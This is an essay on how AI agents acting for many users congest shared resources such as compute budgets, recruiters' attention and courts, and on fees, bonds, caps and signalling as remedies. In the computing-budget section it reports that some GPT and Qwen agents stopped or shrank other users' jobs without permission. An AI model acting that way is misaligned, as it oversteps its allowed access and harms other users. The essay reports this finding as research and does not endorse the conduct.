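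Whether a diverse group of agents is best at avoiding congestion depends on how much capacity they share. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), groups of seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a resource with one to six places, which overloaded whenever more agents tried than it had places. The study compared five kinds of group, from simple agents that in effect tossed independent coins to different language models that learned from experience and formed factions. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, the coin-tossers caused the fewest overloads, and identical agents that learned caused the most because they tended to make the same choice. With more places, the groups of different learning models almost never overloaded the resource.

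With a single place, the most elaborate groups overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, yet their most successful members won 84% of their rounds. The scoring makes this a less impressive example of private gain at public expense, because the winners in an overloaded round were the agents that stayed away. Most of these wins therefore came from staying away, not from using the resource. The comparison also favors the coin-tossers, because Johnson set their probability of trying for a place according to the capacity. With one place, each tries one time in seven, which overloads the resource in about 26% of rounds and leaves it empty in 34%, but the comparison counts only the overloads.

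Johnson used tiny language models to represent what small devices can run, but reports that much larger commercial models did worse in the same game. The results show how correlated choices can overload a scarce resource. They provide little evidence about loyalty, because the agents had no clients and Johnson did not test what would happen if one agent served everybody.

### Separate agents or one coordinator

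*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user of a shared resource had a separate agent with coordinators, which are single agents that act for all the users at once. The study used five leading models and 77 scenarios in four settings, and only some teams could exchange messages. The table gives results for teams with messages, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent cases handled successfully, and the others are percentages of the best possible result.

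| Shared resource | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Separate agents, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Separate agents, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for a software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, groups of friends or colleagues ordered food or booked a trip together, and one member made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

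The remedies that worked suggest that much of these gaps came from something other than the agents' loyalty. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but had received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of the failed orders with Opus 5 and 62% with Sonnet 5, while simply rerunning them rescued 46% and 30%. Letting only a team lead check out helped no more than a plain rerun. Missing messages were therefore a large part of the problem, but agents that had read the request still ignored it in at least 32% of cases.

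The clinic's calendar was full, so fitting in an urgent patient meant moving a routine appointment to another time. Opus 5's agents more often gave their urgent patients a later day to avoid moving a routine visit than they bumped routine patients without rebooking them, as an aggressive advocate might. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list or self-care advice instead of a visit. These agents advocated too weakly for their patients. Their prompts also made them the clinic's own booking desks, so they are an imperfect model of agents that work only for patients.

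Missing facts also caused failures at the clinic, at least for some models. When patients gave all their details in one call, GPT-5.6 Sol's separate agents succeeded in 93% of cases and its coordinator in 97%. When the details were spread over several calls, the separate agents fell to 57%, while the coordinator stayed at 93%. But when Opus 5's agents failed to get a patient of this second kind a timely appointment, some agent had ended up with all the facts in 80% of cases. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before hanging up raised success from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both figures are above the coordinator's, though the coordinator might well have improved with similar instructions.

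In the software queue, four agents each had a bug fix to get into a release, without enough testing time for all four. Their instructions were already to land the most valuable set of fixes and let the least important one wait, so they were not working only for their own users. But they had no agreed order of importance, so an agent willing to wait might not know that it should. In the hardest scenario, giving Opus 5's agents that order raised their result from 65% of the best possible to 97%. Sonnet 5's agents rose only from 55% to 67%, but reached 95% when they were also told that the last fix in the order would be left out. Adding a team lead without any guidance lowered the results to 38% for Opus 5 and 44% for Sonnet 5.

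The computing budget had the largest gaps and is the strongest case for blaming loyalty, since users wanted far more than was available. But larger teams failed partly because most of their members did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5's agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Jobs started automatically, so when nobody cut demand, they used up the budget without finishing. Some GPT and Qwen agents reduced demand by stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without permission, and those runs usually scored higher than runs without such interference. The agents in each team were copies of one model, so they may also all have decided to leave the problem to someone else, but the study did not test this by mixing models.

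In one scenario, four researchers shared a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that AI models produce, but wanted 288 million in total. Rosa wanted 90 million but told her agent that "if the night's tight, bump me and leave a note". Omar wanted 72 million and said his agent could drop as many jobs as it needed to. If both agents had followed these instructions, demand would have fallen to 126 million without any agent being disloyal. Paliskara and colleagues found that adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, improved results for teams of every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

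That still leaves Nadia and Viktor, the other two researchers, wanting 26 million tokens more than the budget allows. Their interests conflict, and better information cannot make both sets of jobs fit. The team lead could settle the matter because the users had told their agents to accept its decisions, so an agent that obeyed the lead was also being loyal to its user. But the lead was instructed to put the budget where it would do the most good, and in some versions it was allowed to give a user nothing. A user who expects to get nothing has much less reason to agree to a lead.

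## Mass outreach and the limits of human attention

The researchers who shared a computing budget could appoint a team lead to divide it, but nobody divides up a recruiter's working day. Anyone may send an application with almost no effort, and most of the burden falls on the recruiter who reads it and on the other applicants waiting their turn. Economists often use the term "commons" for a resource that anyone may use and nobody controls. The standard example is a shared pasture, which each herder overgrazes because the other herders bear most of the damage.

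### Nine extra applications

Suppose each recruiter can read 100 applications and is the best match for 100 applicants. An application that is read has a 20% chance of leading to an offer if the recruiter is the applicant's best match, and a 2% chance otherwise. The table shows how many offers an applicant can expect.

| | Share of applications read | Offers from applying to one recruiter | Offers from applying to ten |
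|---|---|---|---|
| **All the others apply to one** | all | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| **All the others apply to ten** | a tenth | 0.02 | 0.038 |

When all applicants apply only to their best match, recruiters read every application and each applicant can expect 0.20 offers. If one applicant's agent also applies to nine poor matches, that applicant can expect 0.20 + 9 × 0.02 = 0.38 offers. If every agent does this, each recruiter receives 1,000 applications and reads a tenth of them at random, so each applicant can expect only 0.038 offers. Sending ten applications is still the best choice for each agent, because an applicant who went back to applying only to their best match could expect just 0.02 offers.

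The recruiters lose as well. Each still reads 100 applications, but 90 of these now come from poor matches, so each recruiter makes 3.8 offers instead of 20. Most of the offers are therefore lost, whereas in the contests described earlier the prize was still awarded and the parties wasted only their effort.

A fee per application could stop the flood. Suppose an offer is worth $10,000 to an applicant. When recruiters read everything, an application to a poor match is worth 2% of that, or $200, so nobody would pay a $201 fee to send one. Applicants would still apply to their best match, because that application is worth $2,000. Even if the fees benefited nobody, each applicant would have about $1,800 left after paying, compared with $380 in the flood.

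A lower fee would reduce the number of extra applications but not stop them. An extra application is worth just $20 when everyone is mass-applying, but a $30 fee would not be enough because, as some applicants stopped, recruiters would read more of the remaining applications and poor matches would become worth sending again. With a $100 fee, applicants would end up sending an average of one poor match each. A much smaller fee would work if the extra applications were nearly hopeless. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an offer, any fee over $1 would stop them.

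### A simulated market for contractors

The simulation by Krishnan and Imas, in which congestion cut welfare by 88%, also had agents writing to people with limited capacity. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes how customers in the simulation looked for contractors to do jobs ranging from mounting a television to repairing a historic staircase. Each customer had hidden preferences over six contractor features, and a match formed only if it was good enough for both sides. The researchers measured how well the contractor fitted the customer's preferences, minus search costs.

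When every customer in the simulation had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, and the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%. If contractors had answered as many requests as before, the share would have fallen only to about 10%, but the total number of replies also fell by about 80%. The simulation assumes that answering each request takes computing power, which may explain part of this drop. Human contractors might cope better by ignoring most of the messages, or worse if they stopped checking their inboxes.

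The prices that restored most of the lost welfare came from an exchange where customers could use money to show how strongly they wanted a contractor. Prices also made most of the messages unnecessary. If 1,000 customers each write to 1,000 contractors, they send a million messages, but if every customer and contractor posts one price, they send only 2,000. These prices were for the work, not for sending messages, and they would help less in hiring, where employers often fix the salary in advance and care a lot about who gets the job.

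In the same simulation, the agents were useful when the market was small. They captured customers' preferences from ordinary text much better than a standard form did, which improved the matches. Central matching also outperformed individual search when each contact took a lot of attention, because it needed fewer contacts.

### Application volumes and the weak job market

Recruiters face many more applications than they did a few years ago. The recruiting firm Ashby estimates that there are 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). Fortune (2025) reported that applications on LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year and reached 11,000 a minute in June 2025, partly because of AI tools. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, counts about 254 applicants for each job on its platform. Its chief executive,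 Daniel Chait, said that job seekers can pay about $20 for a tool that promises to apply to all of those jobs (Royle, 2026, *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so*).

But people also apply more when jobs are scarce, because those who get no offer keep applying, with or without AI. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, notes that US job openings fell to 7.08 million in August 2026 and that monthly hiring was close to its lowest in ten years, excluding the pandemic.

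Employers also have fewer people to read the applications. *Indeed CEO says the job market is stuck in a 'vicious cycle'* (Fore, 2026) cites Greenhouse figures showing that applications per job rose by 111% between 2022 and 2025, while the number of recruiters fell by 56%. If the number of jobs had stayed the same, each recruiter would have had nearly five times as many applications to read, compared with about twice as many if no recruiters had been cut. More than half of the increase may therefore be unrelated to applicants' agents, although employers may have cut recruiters partly because they had AI of their own.

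Job seekers do credit AI with some of the increase. Manning's *How Job Seekers Are Using AI* reports a survey of 590 job seekers, 86% of whom said AI had enabled them to send more applications each week. Such surveys can't show how many applications they would have sent without AI.

A randomised experiment with employers gives cleaner evidence of what happens when writing becomes easier. Wiles and Horton (2024), in *More, but Worse*, encouraged some employers in an online labour market to let a language model draft their job adverts. These employers spent 40% less time writing and were 20% more likely to post the job, but they were 18% less likely to hire anyone. If the 18% applies to each posted job, the two effects almost cancel, so 20% more adverts led to no more hires. Both groups faced the same economy, so economic conditions can't explain the difference. Job seekers' attention is limited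 too, and the extra adverts used some of it up.

### Courts and software maintainers

Unlike a recruiter, who can ignore nine applications out of ten, a court has to deal with every case. Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied US federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases. People without lawyers filed about 11% of them from 2005 to 2022, 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). If the number of cases with lawyers stayed the same, the rise from 11% to 16.8% means about 63% more cases without them. The growth was clearest in simple disputes, such as consumer credit and foreclosure cases, as one would expect if AI were drafting the documents.

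The cases also seem to involve more work. Shah and Levy's *Pro Se Automation* finds that, in their first 180 days, these cases added 158% more entries to each court's records in 2025 than they did on average before AI. Detection software flagged more than 18% of a sample of 2026 complaints as AI-written, up from almost none.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that this does not prove AI caused the increase. The response calls AI detection a suspect method and says that Shah and Levy ignored older causes of self-representation, such as the economy. It also criticises them for treating people without lawyers as a burden on the courts. That last objection seems right for people with good claims who could never afford a lawyer, since they gain a great deal from being able to file. But a second study, *The New Pro Se* (2026), found no evidence that self-represented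 plaintiffs now win more often, and found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely to be dismissed. AI may be helping some people file cases they would otherwise have rightly dropped.

Software maintainers have received both bad and good AI submissions. At the end of January 2026, the developers of curl, a free program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after a flood of worthless AI-written ones. Ending the payments has much the same effect as charging a fee, since it lowers what a sender can hope to gain. But *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that AI had also helped people write more than a hundred good reports that led to corrections.

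The reports then improved, but the overload continued. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, writes on his blog, daniel.haxx.se, that complaints about "AI slop" have given way to "high quality chaos" since around March 2026. More capable agents can therefore produce less junk and still send maintainers more reports than they can handle. Reports of real flaws are worth reading, and fixing them makes curl's many users safer, but a few maintainers still have to do the work.

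### Postage and refundable bonds

Charging for messages is an old idea from the fight against spam. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) considers a message worth s to its sender and r to its reader, which costs cₛ to send and cᵣ to read. Sender and reader together gain from the message if s + r is greater than cₛ + cᵣ. But when access to the reader is free, the sender sends it whenever s is greater than cₛ, regardless of r and cᵣ.

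Even a perfect filter, which blocks everything the reader would not want, can prevent an exchange that would benefit both sides. Suppose a message is worth $5 to a salesman after his costs, and reading it takes $1 of a customer's time and does nothing for her. The filter blocks it, but if he could pay her $2 to read it, he would gain $3 and she would gain $1.

Loder and colleagues propose an attention bond, a deposit that a stranger must make before a message is delivered. The reader sets the amount and decides afterwards whether to keep it. A recruiter could ask for $250 and return it to every serious candidate. People applying to their best match would then pay nothing, while someone applying to a poor match would almost certainly lose $250 for a chance worth $200. The bond uses the sender's private knowledge of whether the application is serious.

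But a reader who can keep the money has a reason to charge too much. Suppose a message is worth between $0 and $10 to its sender, with all values equally likely, and costs the reader $2 more than it is worth to her. By the formulas in Loder and colleagues' model, a charge of $2 is best for senders and the reader combined, but a reader who always keeps the bond does best by charging $6.

| Charge | Share of messages sent | Reader's average gain per possible message | Total surplus per possible message |
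|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100% | –$2.00 | $3.00 |
| $2 | 80% | $0 | $3.20 |
| $6 | 40% | $1.60 | $2.40 |

At $6, the total is lower than with no charge. But the comparison makes free access look better than it is, because a reader who loses $2 on every message may well stop reading, and then nobody gains anything. Loder and colleagues suggest that the bonds could go to a charity or the government instead. This would remove the reader's reason to overcharge, but readers would not be paid for their time.

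Bonds would also attract fraud. John Levine warns in *Attention Bonds* (2008), on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, that swindlers would trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. This would be easy to do in hiring. Greenhouse's data, which Walker cites, suggest that employers are not actively trying to fill 18% to 22% of advertised jobs in a typical quarter, even though these adverts currently earn them no bonds. Lim adds in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (2008) that spammers can send messages from hijacked computers, whose owners might then get the bill.

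Levine also thought that billing for so many small payments would cost billions of dollars. That objection is weaker now. Shahidi and colleagues point out that Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, lets a site charge AI agents for each page they fetch.

Small fees already work in one large online labour market, where freelancers pay to apply in a currency called coins. Employers there receive about 22 applications per job on average, though the jobs differ too much from Greenhouse's for a fair comparison. In *Sponsored Advertising in Labor Markets*, Filippas, Horton and colleagues (2025) let freelancers bid extra coins for one of three places at the top of an employer's list. Winning a place raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 41%, but employers made no more hires in total, so the winners gained at other applicants' expense.

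A second experiment in the same research programme had better results. The market had long let freelancers state their availability for free, and 88.6% of them claimed to have at least 30 hours a week, however busy they were. The researchers then offered an "available now" badge for about 30 cents a week. LaMontagne reports in *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring?* that employers who could see the badges signed about 2.6% more contracts. The badge probably helped because it saved employers from writing to people who were too busy, whereas the paid places only changed the order of the applications.

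### Caps and identity checks

A cap can have the same effect as a fee without taking anyone's money. If each applicant could send only one application, everyone in the recruiting example would return to 0.20 offers. But a cap that strict would serve most job seekers badly, because they don't know in advance which employer suits them best. A milder version leaves applications unlimited but limits how many each applicant can mark as being of special interest. Weinberg and Zou (2016), in *Signal to noise in matching markets*, show in a model that making applications easier to send can hurt both sides if applicants lack an effective way to show which applications they care about most.

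US medical graduates have used such marks, called preference signals, when applying for specialist training. Otolaryngology, which treats the ear, nose and throat, introduced them in the 2020–21 cycle, and by 2024 each applicant had 25. Kwan, Salib and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018‐2024 With Other Surgical Specialties*, found that successful applicants sent an average of 73 otolaryngology applications in 2022 and 49 in 2024. Orthopaedic surgery and neurosurgery had similar falls. Presumably an application without a signal had become hardly worth sending. The data come from a voluntary survey of people who got a place, and the application system changed in other ways in 2024, so signals may not explain the whole fall. But national figures cited in *Preference Signals and Interview Invitations* also show a fall, with the average otolaryngology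 programme receiving 354 applications in 2023 and 259 in 2024.

Greenhouse now lets each job seeker mark one application a month as a "dream job". Chait says these applicants get hired at about five times the usual rate. Many of them were probably better matches to begin with, so the mark itself may raise their chances by much less.

Any cap on applications depends on knowing who is applying. If one person can open ten accounts, a limit of one application per account allows that person ten. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove each account belongs to a different human, including one that scans irises. Such a check would make caps, bans and reputations much harder to evade, but it would not reduce the number of applications by itself, because a person with a verified account can still tell an agent to apply everywhere. Levine mentions the argument that, once e-mail had reliable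 identity checks, reputation systems could deal with spam more directly than payments could.

### Agents that read for the recruiter

AI can also increase the amount of attention available. Suppose each recruiter has an agent that judges all 1,000 applications as well as the recruiter would. It finds 20 suitable people among the 100 best matches and another 18 among the 900 poor ones. If there are jobs for all of them, each applicant can now expect 0.38 offers, nearly twice as many as when everyone applied only once. Mass applications then lead to a more thorough search that benefits both recruiters and applicants, and the only expense is computing.

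This is the best hope for defenders of loyal agents, but it depends on whether senders can easily fake what the filter checks. If agents can make all ten applications look equally suitable, the filter does no better than picking 100 at random, and everyone is back at 0.038 offers. Loder and colleagues described a similar arms race over spam, with senders sometimes adapting to a new filter within two hours. Many of their tricks were misspellings, which a modern language model would recognise, but a language model can also rewrite a thousand applications to suit a thousand adverts. Chait says that the applications "all start to look the same", and that employers' filters and applicants' tools escalate each other in a "doom loop". In the Greenhouse survey that Walker cites, only 21% of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't rejecting qualified people.

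A filter can avoid this by relying on information that is hard to fake. Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, model an employer who can see applicants' qualifications and work history but must judge everything else from reports that some applicants can manipulate far more easily than others. As those differences grow, the best hiring rule comes to depend on the visible record alone. That stops the arms race, but it shuts out capable people with a thin record, such as school leavers and parents returning to work. Qian and Yu propose accepting people with strong records directly and giving some of the others a separate route in which their reports count.

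Greenhouse has bought a company whose AI can interview every applicant. Chait expects this to discourage mass applications, because nobody wants to sit through a thousand interviews. The deterrent depends on interviews taking up applicants' own time, so it will stop working if they can send an agent instead without the employer noticing. AI interviews also put some people off applying. In another Greenhouse survey that Walker cites, 38% of applicants said they had abandoned an application because it included an AI interview, and nothing suggests that they were the poor matches. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation*, a field experiment with 4,562 job seekers, found that about a quarter fewer took part when they learned that AI would do the matching.

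### Who cannot pay

Fees also exclude people for reasons unrelated to how well they match. Someone with $100 in the bank can't pay a $250 fee, even for an application worth $2,000 to them. A refundable bond has the same problem, because they still need the money up front. Levine made this point about poorer countries, where a two-dollar bond could take much of a student's weekly spending money and many people had no bank account to pay it from.

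US colleges often charge for applications, but the fees don't seem to limit all students equally. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) cites figures from the 2021–22 admissions cycle in which students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. Richer students may send more for other reasons too, such as better advice, but a fee that a wealthy family hardly notices does little to limit how many applications their child sends.

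Giving everyone the same number of free credits avoids most of this. A billionaire and a bus driver each get one "dream job" credit a month and must choose which employer to spend it on. The credits must not be for sale, or the billionaire will buy the driver's. Credits also don't suit every recipient equally well. A court can't tell someone with two good claims to save one for next year, so it would have to keep charging fees and waive them for people who can't pay.

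## Signals that lose their meaning when effort becomes cheap

A letter written for one particular job used to work a little like an application fee. It took time, so few people wrote one for a job they had no hope of getting. Unlike a fee, it could also tell an employer something about the writer, if capable people find a good letter easier to write than others do. Such a letter is a costly signal, an action that reveals a hidden quality because it is harder for people who lack that quality.

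Signaling theory comes from the economist Michael Spence, who in 1973 applied it mainly to education. In the podcast episode *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Benzell and Fradkin use the simpler example of a tribe that admits only people who have killed a lion. The tribe doesn't need the dead lion, but killing one is a useful test because it is much harder for the weak and timid. Once the tribe has guns, the test no longer screens them out.

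### Spence's model with a hundred applicants

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are able. Employers can't tell which, but would pay an able worker $200 more. Writing a tailored letter takes $100 worth of an able applicant's time, because she knows the work and quickly sees what the job needs. It takes $300 worth of anyone else's time. An able applicant therefore gains $100 by writing a letter, while anyone else would lose $100. Only the able applicants write letters, so employers are right to pay $200 more to people who send them. This is a separating equilibrium, in which different kinds of applicant act differently and so reveal which kind they are.

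Now every applicant gets a loyal agent that can write an equally good letter for $10. If employers kept paying $200 extra for a letter, everyone would send one. Employers would notice that only half the senders are able and cut the extra pay to the average, $100. Everyone would still send a letter, because employers would assume that anyone who didn't lacked ability. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which all kinds of applicant act alike, so employers can no longer learn anything about ability from the letter. Nobody has to lie, so a rule requiring honesty would not prevent this.

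Each applicant now gains $90, which is $10 less than before for the able and $90 more for the others. The effect on the able depends on how rare they are. If only 20 of the 100 applicants were able, the extra pay would fall to $40, and each able applicant would gain $30 instead of $100. If 80 were able, each would gain $150, more than before, because they would no longer have to spend $100 to distinguish themselves from the other 20.

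The effect on total surplus depends on what employers did with the information. If able people produce $200 more in any job, the letters only determined who got the extra pay, and the time spent on them was wasted, as in a contest. Suppose instead that able people produce more only in 50 demanding jobs. The letters let employers put all 50 able people in those jobs. Without that information, employers fill the jobs at random and get only 25 able people.

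| | Spending on letters | Extra output of able workers | Output less spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability matters in every job:** letters by hand | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| **Ability matters in every job:** letters by agents | $1,000 | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| **Ability matters in half the jobs:** letters by hand | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| **Ability matters in half the jobs:** letters by agents | $1,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |

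The agents save $4,000 of effort in both cases. In the second case they also destroy $5,000 worth of sorting, so the market as a whole is worse off.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

The best evidence on the size of these effects comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. To measure how well proposals were tailored to the job, they had a language model score each proposal in a large sample 0, 1 or 2 on each of nine questions. Five questions concerned the particular job, such as whether the freelancer had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The job-specific questions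 counted double, and a proposal that nearly copied another by the same freelancer scored zero on them.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a score one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by about $26. By the spring and summer of 2024, it was worth only about $15. Before the release, freelancers had spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the advert and writing the proposal, but those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

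After ChatGPT's release, the freelancers who won jobs with more tailored proposals no longer did better work. Proposals written with the platform's own AI tool averaged 11.9 points out of 18, against 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones that took longest tended to score lower. Scores varied more than before, so proposals had not all become alike. Freelancers who spent more time on an application still tended to do better work, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

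Galdin and Silbert observed all of this while AI was also changing what freelancers could do and which jobs employers wanted done. To isolate the effect of the lost signal, they estimated a version of Spence's model using data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so employers had to choose by price, ratings and other visible facts.

| Simulated effect of removing proposals | Change |
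|---|---|
| How often employers hire from the most able fifth | –19% |
| How often employers hire from the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning price | –5% |
| Workers' surplus | –4% |
| Employers' surplus | up by less than 1% |
| Total surplus | –1% |

Able freelancers lose work because they tend to have higher costs and can no longer use proposals to show that they are worth a higher price. Employers get worse workers but pay less, so they end up about as well off as before. Total surplus falls only a little, partly because the freelancers who replace the able ones tend to have lower costs and partly because nobody spends time on proposals any more.

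The simulated market is more extreme than the real one in 2024, when a tailored proposal had lost a bit less than half its value. Employers in the simulation also have no new ways to judge applicants. But the jobs were worth at most $250. A bad hire could do far more damage in a hospital than on a small website, so we can infer little from the 1% loss about markets like that.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied the effects of a writing tool that Freelancer.com launched suddenly in April 2023, only for members on certain paid plans. They examined 5.8 million applications over eight months and measured tailoring by the keywords a proposal shared with the advert. Access to the tool increased tailoring, most of all among people who had previously written generic proposals. Across the market, the link between tailoring and callbacks (an employer starting a private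 conversation with an applicant) fell by 52%.

That link fell by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for those written without it. Freelancers who wrote their own proposals therefore seem to have lost part of the reward for doing so because others had started using AI. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's terms, this is an effect through z, since a proposal's value depends on who else is sending them, and no price makes the tool's users bear the loss they cause. The 36% may overstate the effect on proposals written without AI, because some freelancers were probably using ChatGPT instead of the platform's tool.

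Employers who had hired on the platform before reduced the weight they gave tailored proposals by about half, and newer employers reduced it by a little over a quarter. Both groups began doing so within a month of the launch. The link between callbacks and freelancers' past ratings grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of jobs filled, the number completed, or freelancers' earnings. These results are consistent with a small loss of total surplus, but both studies use the same platform, and Cui and colleagues follow the market for only five months after the launch.

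### Whether AI helps the able more

AI can make application letters more or less informative, depending on which applicants it helps more. Suppose that without AI, able applicants' letters would score 6 out of 10 and other applicants' letters would score 4. If AI adds 1 point to the able applicants' letters and 3 to the others, all the letters score 7 and the employer can't use them to tell the applicants apart. If it adds 3 points to the able applicants' letters and 1 to the others, the scores are 9 and 5, and able applicants are easier to identify than before.

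Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, build a model in which the result depends on how people's expertise relates to how much AI improves their pitch. As an example of AI favouring experts, they describe a demonstration in which a trained artist and a novice each made pictures with and without an image generator. The tool improved their work, but the artist knew which techniques and styles to ask for and gained much more.

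Cowgill and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2023, in which 343 people pitched themselves for a job or pitched a business idea. Each person wrote about one field they had worked in and one they had not, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with relevant experience judged how likely each writer was to be an expert, knowing which pitches involved ChatGPT. The researchers report that ChatGPT increased screening errors by 4% to 9%.

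This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The 4% measures how uncertain the evaluators were rather than how often they were wrong, and the 9% depends on taking logarithms of the errors. The average squared error rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, a difference that could easily be chance. Still, the evaluators seem to have trusted the AI-assisted pitches less, since they offered an average of $39 for an independent check, such as a background investigation, compared with $37 for pitches written without ChatGPT.

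Evaluators judged writers from countries where English is not a main language more accurately when those writers used ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that experts in those countries knew enough of their trade's English vocabulary to guide ChatGPT well, while non-experts did not. If so, the benefit may shrink as models need less guidance.

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad et al., 2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved weak applicants' letters most, but these applicants did not get more interviews because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good human-written letters more. A human-written letter can therefore still work as a signal, but only where recruiters can recognise one, and an agent that imitates its client's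 style would make such letters harder to recognise.

Writing that takes little effort is most clearly useful when applicants want to inform employers rather than impress them. Galdin and Silbert point out that a language model could help people explain which kinds of job they want, which would improve matches in a market where jobs are easier to find. If a programmer would hate maintaining old code, both she and the employer gain when her agent says so. But when fifty people want the same job, each has a reason to claim that it is exactly the kind they want.

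### More writing and better tools

Employers could try to restore the old signal by asking for more writing. Suppose an agent reduces the cost of a tailored piece to $10 for able applicants and $12 for everyone else, who need longer to check and correct it. One piece no longer shows who is able. But 17 pieces cost an able applicant $170 and anyone else $204, slightly more than the $200 they could gain. If employers expect 17 pieces, only able applicants will write them, and the writing is as informative as it was before AI. Able applicants now spend $170 instead of $100, so everyone would have been at least as well off without the agents.

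This is one of the main results of *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari 2026), which also models the companies that sell the help. In the example, if the tool became slightly better for weak applicants, so that each piece cost them $11, able applicants would have to write 19 pieces. A supplier that charges by the piece would sell more, even though the weak applicants would buy nothing.

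In other cases in the model, the supplier earns more by selling to weak applicants who want to pass for strong ones, while the strong write by hand. It may then charge less than cost for usage and make its money from membership fees. If several suppliers offer the same finished tool, competition pushes the price down to the cost of computing, and in Vaccari's model the letters then fully reveal ability again. But revealing it can take more effort than under a monopoly. Competition may also never arrive, because a second supplier would expect prices too low to recover the cost of developing its tool.

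An employer has little reason to drop a useless writing requirement, because applicants do the work. Qian and Yu show that when applicants differ greatly in how easily they can polish their materials, an employer who cares only about the quality of its hires picks almost the same people as a planner who also counts applicants' effort as a loss. Yet the employer's rule may demand so much effort that the job is barely worth applying for. Removing the requirement would then help applicants and hardly change who gets hired.

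When employers also use AI to read letters, a letter may reveal more about the tool than about the applicant. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models as writers and nine as evaluators, using ten job descriptions and fifty candidates for each. The evaluators consistently preferred letters by certain models, whatever the candidate's qualifications, and they favoured their own writing. Letters by models that run on an applicant's own hardware did worst. A loyal agent should therefore advise its client to use whichever model the employer's software favours. Some evaluators were much more biased than others, so employers could avoid some of this bias by choosing their software carefully.

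### Trials, tests and interviews

A better replacement for the letter would be a task that an agent cannot do for its client. Suppose a supervised work trial, including preparation, costs an able applicant $50 of time and anyone else $250. The trial then separates able applicants from the rest, at half of what the old letter cost the able ones. But the employer has to supervise it, and recruiters are already short of time.

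More supervised testing does not always give employers more information either, because sellers of AI help respond to it. In one of Vaccari's examples, raising the minimum amount of testing leads the supplier to stop serving strong applicants and instead help weak ones imitate them, so employers learn less.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) gives some evidence that tests without AI can reveal differences that do not show in records of AI-assisted work. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that does not enforce limits on AI, and linked some of them to two international contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. It looked for signs of AI use in people's practice, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among users who never reached the supervised contests, those with stronger signs improved slightly less. Among those who started in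 the AI era and reached the contest for university teams, the users whose practice had shifted most toward these signs tended to be on higher-scoring teams.

One explanation is that some people let AI do their practice for them while others use it to learn faster, and only a test without AI shows the difference. But Yao could not observe AI use directly, and ambitious people may differ in other ways. Also, if people will use AI on the job, an employer may care more about how well they work with it than about what they can do alone.

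Another option is to allow AI but set tasks on which expertise still matters. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) distinguishes mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code, from creative effort, such as deciding how to approach an unfamiliar problem. In its model, AI replaces only mechanistic effort. A take-home test still separates people by ability if it depends enough on creative effort, but once AI is good enough at the mechanistic part, everyone relies on it and results no longer depend on ability.

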